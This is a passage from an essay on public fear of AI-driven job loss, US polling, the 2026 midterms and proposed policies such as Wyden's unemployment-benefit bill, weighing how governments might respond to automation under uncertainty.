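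Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India with the same questionnaire. Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. One set of questions measured how large a guaranteed income, as a percentage of current salary, would persuade people to leave their job. Workers who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would accept 2 to 4 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in perceived threat.

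Fear of AI may therefore be making some people less attached to jobs they still have. Jacobs cautions that the cause could instead be a gloomy outlook, which might lead people both to expect automation and to accept less money. If fear is the cause, it has effects before any job disappears, and in more than one country.

### The country's most important problem

AI is much less salient than these levels of concern suggest. Gallup regularly asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people answer in their own words. The table shows selected answers from Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

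| Percent naming it, 2026 | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and technology | under 0.5 | 1 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Unemployment or jobs | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Immigration | 14 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of living | 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| Government and poor leadership | 28 | 28 | 26 | 26 | 28 | 25 | 30 |

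The two readings of 1 percent in late summer are not evidence of a rise. Gallup interviewed 1,200 people in July, and in a sample of that size the difference between "under 0.5" and 1 percent can be a couple of people. Those who gave this answer may not all have been thinking about jobs, since the category covers any complaint about technology. Hardly more people named unemployment, compared with 24 percent in November 1939, when far more people were out of work.

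People respond very differently when a pollster mentions AI. In July 2026, 49 percent told Pew they were very concerned about "the role of AI in the economy", compared with 44 percent for people being unable to find work and 69 percent for the cost of healthcare (Pew Research Center, 2026). By early October, the share very concerned about finding work had risen to 48 percent, while the share for AI was still about half. Some of the people concerned about AI may have been thinking of data centres' electricity use or a stock-market bubble rather than job loss.

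The same contrast appeared in 2016, when almost nobody named automation unless prompted. In 2026 the belief is stronger and much more personal, but very few people rank the issue first.

### Ahead of the statistics, or another false alarm?

The public may have noticed real displacement before economists could prove it, as it seems to have done with Chinese imports. Workers single out entry-level jobs, where payroll data show the largest gap. Fear has risen most among graduates and the young, who are more exposed to AI than most workers. Unlike in the 1930s and around 1960, alarm has become widespread while unemployment is only about 4 percent, so a slump cannot explain it.

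But many people would have given the same answers if AI had taken no jobs. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) argues that AI job losses are much rarer than people think and that frightening headlines have shaped opinion. It also mentions remote work and employers' reluctance to train inexperienced staff as other possible reasons for weak hiring. Remote work explains little of the gap in the ADP data, but differences in education may explain about half of it, so the cause is still in doubt.

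A bigger difficulty is that people may be reacting to headlines rather than to job losses they have seen. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) reports that 71 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos in August 2025 that they were concerned AI would put "too many people out of work permanently". The poll came before most of the recent rise in personal fear, and very few of the people concerned could have seen that happen.

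Whether the public is right depends on the belief. It is too early to say that people are wrong to predict that AI will reduce employment over ten or twenty years. The belief that AI is taking entry-level opportunities fits the best available data, though economists may still find another main cause. The belief that AI is already the main reason Americans are out of work is almost certainly wrong, but none of these surveys asked about it, so it is unknown how many people hold it.

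If employers hired more young people for exposed jobs while using AI even more heavily, the false-alarm reading would be much more plausible. A recession would make the question harder to settle, because fear of AI would probably rise along with unemployment, whatever caused the job losses.

### Dates for AI

| Event | United States |
|---|---|
| Displacement starts | late 2022 at the earliest |
| Affected workers recognize it | by May 2026 |
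| Wider public recognizes it | by May 2026, if asked directly |
| Experts measure it | 2025, cause disputed |
| Policy begins | disclosure rules only |

All of these dates assume that AI caused at least part of the gap among young workers. Both recognition dates come from CNBC's survey of students and workers, and either group could have reached its view a year or two earlier. Measured by these dates, the recognition lag was at most about three and a half years. Economists published their first estimates within three years, so they and the public may have noticed at almost the same time.

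## How fast politics could respond to rapid AI automation

Americans took at most about three and a half years to connect AI with a loss of entry-level jobs. How much a delay of that length matters depends on how fast displacement is growing. If the total number of displaced workers doubles every *d* years and recognition takes *L* years, the total grows by this factor before people recognize it:

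growth factor = 2^(L ÷ d)

Suppose a technology has displaced 100,000 workers and the public takes three years to recognize it. If the total doubles every ten years, it will have reached about 123,000 by then. If it doubles every year, it will have reached 800,000.

| Displacement doubles every | Six-month lag | One-year lag | Three-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2 |
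| 1 year | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 64 |

How much displacement grows before people recognize it depends only on the ratio of the recognition lag to the doubling time. If displacement doubled every year, people would have to recognize it in under four months to do as well as a society that took three years to recognize displacement that doubled every ten years.

Nobody knows how quickly job displacement by AI is doubling, and the available indicators give different estimates. American employers attributed 2.6 times as many job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 as in the same period a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of about nine months. The employment gap among young workers in exposed jobs widened from 15 to 19 percent in eleven months, which implies a doubling time of nearly three years. Over a three-year lag, displacement would grow about 18-fold at the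 first rate and about twofold at the second. Neither rate can continue for long, because employers would run out of exposed jobs to cut.

### When everyone can see the shock

The calculation assumes that recognition takes the same time however fast jobs disappear, which is probably wrong. People may instead notice once displacement reaches a certain size, whatever its speed. If that size is one million workers and 100,000 have been displaced so far, recognition would take 3.3 doublings, which is 33 years if the total doubles every ten years and 3.3 years if it doubles every year.

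Rapid job loss can shorten the time it takes to recognize the problem without shortening the time it takes to act on it. Most of the extra damage from fast displacement would then come after recognition, while the government was deciding what to do. If Congress took two years to act, the number of displaced workers would grow from one million to 1.15 million in the slow case and to four million in the fast one.

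In March 2020 the lags in recognizing job losses and responding to them almost disappeared. As the coronavirus spread, new American claims for unemployment benefits rose from about 280,000 to 3.3 million in one week. Congress had already passed a relief law on March 18. The Senate passed another, the CARES Act, 96 to 0 on March 25, the night before the government published the 3.3 million figure. President Trump signed it two days later. The act added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them to self-employed people. The committee that dates recessions took only about four months to announce that one had started, compared with a year for the 2007 recession.

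Job loss from AI would probably be harder to recognize than the pandemic job losses of 2020. The cause was obvious then because governors had ordered businesses to close. The losses came as layoffs, in every state within the same few weeks, and most people expected them to be temporary. AI seems so far to have reduced hiring more than it has increased layoffs, and employers disagree in public about whether it is responsible. Political responses can also be slow even when everyone can see the job losses. The Depression began in 1929, but Congress did not create unemployment insurance until 1935.

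The CARES Act also shows that a government can't improvise the systems it needs to deliver aid. Many states' benefit computers were too old to pay each worker a set percentage of lost wages, so Congress chose a flat $600. Congress also set a fixed end date instead of linking the payment to labour market conditions, so the extra money stopped at the end of July 2020, when unemployment was still about 10 percent.

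### Would two points of unemployment cause a backlash?

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, by the political economist Andrew Hall, argued in May 2026 that the United States had anxiety about AI but no backlash, which Hall defines as demands for specific, punitive policies. Almost nobody named AI as the country's main problem, bills in state legislatures were modest, and the parties disagreed once pollsters asked about details. Hall predicts that a real backlash will start if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people have a clear story that AI is to blame.

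Hall calls the number "obviously arbitrary" but gives a basis for it. Recent estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each additional percentage point of unemployment. If unemployment rose two points before the 2028 election, the Republicans could therefore lose two points of the vote. A loss of that size would have turned Trump's 2024 victory into a defeat.

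On that reasoning, the threshold should be lower than two points. Trump would have lost in 2024 without Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and his largest margin in those states was 1.7 points, in Pennsylvania. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so losing about 0.9 points to the Democrats would have been enough to defeat him. If those voters had stayed home instead, he would have had to lose 1.7 points. The threshold also depends on how close a single election was, so the same method would give a much higher one after a landslide.

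Losing an election is also different from a backlash as Hall defines it. American unemployment rose by 2.7 points between 1956 and 1958, and magazines blamed automation, which seems to meet both of Hall's conditions. Congress responded four years later with a retraining programme. In the November 2026 midterms, by contrast, the president's party lost heavily while unemployment was about 4 percent. Hall also acknowledges that the estimates come from periods when output and employment mostly moved together, whereas AI might raise output while reducing employment.

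The unemployment rate could also be slow to reach the threshold. Two points of the October 2026 labour force is 3.4 million people, and the number of displaced workers who are unemployed at any time depends on how long they take to find work:

extra unemployed = workers displaced per year × average search in years

AI would have to displace almost 14 million workers a year to keep 3.4 million of them unemployed if each job search lasts three months, or 3.4 million a year if each lasts a year. Hall cites a survey in which economists forecast 6 percent unemployment in 2030 if AI advances rapidly, just under two points above the October rate. They expected a larger fall in the share of people working or looking for work, which would not count toward Hall's threshold.

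Hall is more convincing on how far a backlash could spread. In research Hall cites, voters judge the economy partly by what happens to people like themselves, so a layoff also affects the votes of friends and neighbours. That fits the August 2026 poll in which more than a quarter of young adults had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had.

### Should AI companies measure or redistribute?

Some AI companies have proposed large reforms in advance. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour week without a pay cut, a public wealth fund and a robot tax. Anthropic has suggested taxes on computing power and a version of trade adjustment assistance for automation. Hall thinks such offers will fail because lasting social contracts have come from conflict between organized groups, and the workers who would bargain over a new one haven't organized yet. Once they lose their jobs, they may demand far more than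 the companies have offered.

Hall would rather the companies supplied data on how customers use AI and on early signs of displacement. They could also make commitments that take effect automatically, such as sharing profits if unemployment reaches a certain level. Companies may refuse to sign a commitment that depends on unemployment alone, because they will not want to pay for a recession they did not cause. If the commitment depends on unemployment due to AI, they will argue about the cause.

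Hall also claims that no major American economic policy of modern times preceded the disruption it was meant to address. Trade adjustment assistance, which came before the tariff cuts of the 1960s, is only a partial counterexample, because it helped nobody for its first seven years.

In *AIPolitics 15*, a reply to Hall, the political scientist Kyle Saunders agreed that the labour backlash had not arrived. The evidence Saunders cited included economists' forecasts and a study in which 89 percent of firms using AI reported no effect on productivity, but Saunders warned that most of it was tentative or covered only the early years of adoption. Saunders thought a different backlash was already under way, in which politicians and journalists treated "AI populism" as a movement.

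Saunders disagrees with Hall mainly about who would get the data. Anthropic publishes regular figures on how people use its models, which also helps it present itself as responsible. Saunders cites New York Times reporting that OpenAI held back several internal studies, including long-run economic forecasts. Government evaluations of AI models go to commerce and security officials, but not to any body that represents displaced workers.

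This is a serious objection to relying on AI companies, though better access would solve only part of the problem. A company can count how often customers hand tasks to its software, but it usually can't see whether those customers then hired fewer people, which is what a government would need to know.

### Early effects may look ordinary

Even good data could mislead people for some years. In *AI & Jobs*, an essay on the timing of policy, Anton Leicht argues that AI will affect work in two phases. In the first, AI is better or cheaper than people at some tasks, and the economy adjusts much as it did to earlier machines. Cheaper software increases demand for software, people move into work that AI does badly, and new occupations appear. Some workers lose out, but total employment holds up.

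The second phase starts when AI becomes autonomous enough to do whole jobs without human help and general enough to do so in most fields, which leaves displaced workers with few places to go. Leicht suspects this phase will come perhaps five years after the first.

If Leicht is right, warnings of mass displacement will look mistaken just before they come true. Employment will be stable, new jobs will be appearing, and politicians will have learned to ignore the warnings. British economists seem to have drawn similar reassurance from mechanical spinning before power looms spread.

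The argument's weakness is that it can't be tested during the first phase, because people who expect no second phase also predict stable employment. Saunders takes seriously the economist Alex Imas's argument that, as AI makes other things cheaper, people will spend more on services where they value having a human provider, such as care and teaching. In that case, displaced workers would keep finding jobs. Leicht recognizes the problem and recommends collecting much more detailed data on automation from statistical agencies and AI companies, and avoiding claims that mass job loss is imminent.

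Leicht also supports modest help for workers during the first phase, such as insurance against lower wages. This help would be useful even if the second phase never came.

### AI and the 2024 vote

The places that adopted robots fastest moved towards Donald Trump in 2016. The first evidence on AI points the other way. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, compared 2,715 American counties between the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024. They measured AI adoption from online job advertisements:

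AI adoption = sum over occupations of (change in the share of the county's job adverts that mention AI skills × the occupation's share of county employment in about 2009)

An increase of one standard deviation in the share of job adverts asking for AI skills, or roughly one more advert per thousand, was associated with a Democratic vote share 3.4 points higher than it would otherwise have been. The Democrats lost ground nationally between the two elections, so this mostly means that they lost less where employers wanted AI skills.

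Antoniades and colleagues offer two explanations. In Republican areas, moderate voters seem to have rewarded the president's party for a strong local economy. In Democratic areas, AI jobs attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic. Survey data give the first explanation some support, since moderates in counties with more AI adverts were less likely to be unemployed and more positive about the economy.

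The study cannot show how voters respond when AI takes jobs, because it measures employers' demand for workers with AI skills. A county where firms had stopped hiring junior programmers because of AI, but nobody advertised for AI specialists, would count as having adopted no AI. The president in 2024 was a Democrat, and under a Republican president the gain from a strong economy might have gone to the Republicans instead.

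The size of the effect is also doubtful, because one advert in a thousand seems a small change to move more than three voters in a hundred. Autor and his co-authors measured Chinese exports to other countries so that local conditions in the United States could not distort their results. The AI study used adverts from the same county as the votes it was explaining, so a local boom might have produced both. Antoniades and colleagues controlled for many local differences and found no similar pattern between 2016 and 2020, so a local boom is a less likely explanation, but they could not rule it out. Their estimate for the Democrats' margin of victory, about half a point, is also hard to reconcile with a 3.4-point rise in vote share, which would normally change the margin by more.

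### AI and jobs in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published the day after the vote, Hashim (2026) reported that they might hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, and judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local contests. AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1 percent, in a post-election poll described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). When the same pollster asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, AI companies and data centres ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies.

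The clearest votes on AI concerned data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credits this opposition with helping to shape key races. But voters objected to data centres because of electricity bills, water use and the environment, so the results are poor evidence of anger about jobs. One pollster did hear focus group participants complain that hardly anyone works in data centres.

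Candidates used the issue far more than before. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding the industry to account, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024 (*The AI Election*, 2026). The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. In the last week, Democrats spent $4 million on AI advertisements in four competitive House districts (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). In Pennsylvania, the Democratic candidate Paige Cognetti compared technology companies with the big companies of the past that had "left us with their mess to clean up" (Garekar, 2026, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*).

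In another essay, *AI & Jobs*, Leicht had predicted before the midterms that Democrats would be more likely than Republicans to campaign against AI over jobs. Republicans held the presidency and had allied themselves with technology companies, while the workers most exposed to AI were young, urban and mostly Democratic. Democrats did campaign against the industry, but jobs were not their main theme. Voters raised the subject anyway. Mills reported on a panel where Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said that young union members in Michigan feared for the careers they were starting. Mamo admitted that politicians did not yet have strong answers, and that it was hard to tell which layoffs automation had caused.

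### A ban on superintelligence

The most radical bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency wrote safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress.

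Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* that both sponsors of the bill have warned of mass job loss. But the bill followed a series of cyberattacks involving AI, and Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention jobs. The bill could still prevent much job loss, since a system that matched people at most tasks could do most jobs. Such a severe demand while unemployment was low also suggests that fear of losing control of AI could produce a backlash before job loss does.

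Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a strong AI safety law early in 2027, though it would need President Trump's signature. The law would require testing and approval of the most powerful models but would not help anyone who had lost a job.

### Proposals for displaced workers

Senator Ron Wyden introduced the main proposal on unemployment benefits on October 23, 2026, along with one on contributions from data centres (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). Most states now pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, but under Wyden's bill they could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, 2026). The bill would also stop states from offering fewer than 26 weeks, pay "transition wages" to people who retrain, and create a jobseeker allowance (U.S.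 Senate, *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, 2026). Earlier American proposals for such an allowance covered people with too little work history for ordinary benefits, including new graduates, the group in which AI's effects are most likely to have appeared.

Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make the AI industry pay into an "AI Horizon Fund" to pay for training and to support people who lose their jobs. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, 2026) lists a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the president of the Teamsters union among the bill's supporters. Another supporter, the technologist Jason Goldman, recalled that in the early years of internet platforms, policy arrived "years after the consequences did".

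Two senators, one from each party, want the government to collect better data on AI and work, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). States have gone further than Congress in limiting the use of AI. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) describes Illinois laws that prohibit using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. New York legislators have proposed taxing companies that replace workers, or withholding subsidies from those companies. New Jersey legislators have introduced bills that would give displaced workers a right to retraining.

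### Which policies need the right cause?

Brookings sorts these ideas into brakes on automation, incentives that steer employers and workers, buffers against lost income, and deeper shifts such as a shorter working week. It also helps to compare them by what happens if the government is wrong about what caused the job losses.

| Policy | Must the government identify AI's role? | If AI is not the main cause |
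|---|---|---|
| Tax on robots or AI, to protect jobs | Yes, to decide what to tax | Raises employers' costs and restores few jobs |
| Limits on deploying AI | Yes, for each occupation | Prevents useful applications and restores few jobs |
| Aid reserved for workers displaced by AI | Yes, for each claim | Excludes most people who need help |
| Unemployment insurance | No | Still supports people who lost jobs |
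| Extra aid triggered by job data | No | Still arrives when jobs are scarce |
| Wage insurance | No | Still supports people who took worse-paid jobs |

A robot tax could even make matters worse if imports are closing factories, because taxing the machines that keep the remaining factories competitive will close more of them. Misjudging the cause of job losses matters less for a tax meant only to raise money, since the revenue is useful whatever the cause. There may also be reasons to limit deployment other than protecting jobs. Illinois might reasonably want human therapists for the sake of patients, even if AI therapists would not have put anyone out of work.

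Aid reserved for job losses from one cause has a poor record. Trade adjustment assistance, which required proof that trade was to blame, brought far less extra money to places hit by Chinese imports than disability benefits did. A programme for workers displaced by AI would be harder to run, because officials can count imports at the border but have no similar way to count jobs lost to AI. Brookings points out that every existing tracker of these losses relies on indirect signs, such as layoffs in exposed occupations. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids the problem by recommending a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason".

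Policies that help workers regardless of why they lost jobs or pay also have gaps. Unemployment insurance would have done little for the handloom weavers, most of whom stayed in work as their pay collapsed. Wage insurance, which pays part of the difference between a worker's old and new wages, would have suited them better. Neither policy helps a graduate who has never had a job. Benefits that end after a year are designed for people who can find work again, so if AI permanently reduced the number of jobs, the government would eventually need to recognize that the loss was permanent.

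The choice of trigger matters as much as the benefit. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in October and would have to rise by 4.4 points, or 7.5 million people, before Wyden's 52 weeks of benefits began. That is more than twice the rise that Hall thinks would start a backlash. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a much more sensitive trigger, with automatic payments starting when the three-month average unemployment rate is half a point, or about 850,000 people, above its low in the previous year. A sensitive trigger sometimes gives a false alarm, as Sahm's did in 2024, when no recession followed. Both triggers would miss displaced workers who gave up looking for a job. A trigger based on the share of people in work, perhaps with a separate one for the young, would count more of them.

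### False alarms and late responses

Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers now. Whether that is right depends on the policy. Let *p* be the probability that rapid displacement is coming. Acting early is worthwhile if:

p × cost of acting late > (1 − p) × cost of acting on a false alarm

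If acting late would do nine times as much harm as acting on a false alarm, a government should act when it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that the threat is real. If the harms are equal, it should wait until that chance passes 50 percent.

Extra unemployment benefits that start only when jobs become scarce would cost little if the alarm about automation proved false. If an ordinary recession triggered them, the payments would go to people who need them anyway. Longer benefits may lead some people to search longer for work, and employers or taxpayers have to fund them, but these drawbacks are familiar and Congress can reverse them. Collecting better data would cost even less.

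A broad limit on deploying AI is riskier than providing benefits. If the alarm were false, everyone would give up cheaper services and perhaps better medicine to protect jobs that were never in danger, and the protected occupations would lobby to keep the limit. But if AI were about to displace workers faster than they could find other jobs, a limit might be one of the few ways to slow the displacement, while benefits could only soften its effects. Justifying a limit therefore requires stronger evidence than justifying benefits, both that displacement is coming and that AI is the cause.

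Waiting for that evidence is riskier when displacement grows quickly. Over a one-year wait, the number of displaced workers grows by 7 percent if it doubles every ten years, and by 100 percent if it doubles every year. Even if Congress passes a law early, the law can take time to go into effect. Wyden's bill would give states until January 2028 to guarantee 26 weeks of benefits. If displacement were doubling every year, it would more than double between the bill's introduction and that deadline.
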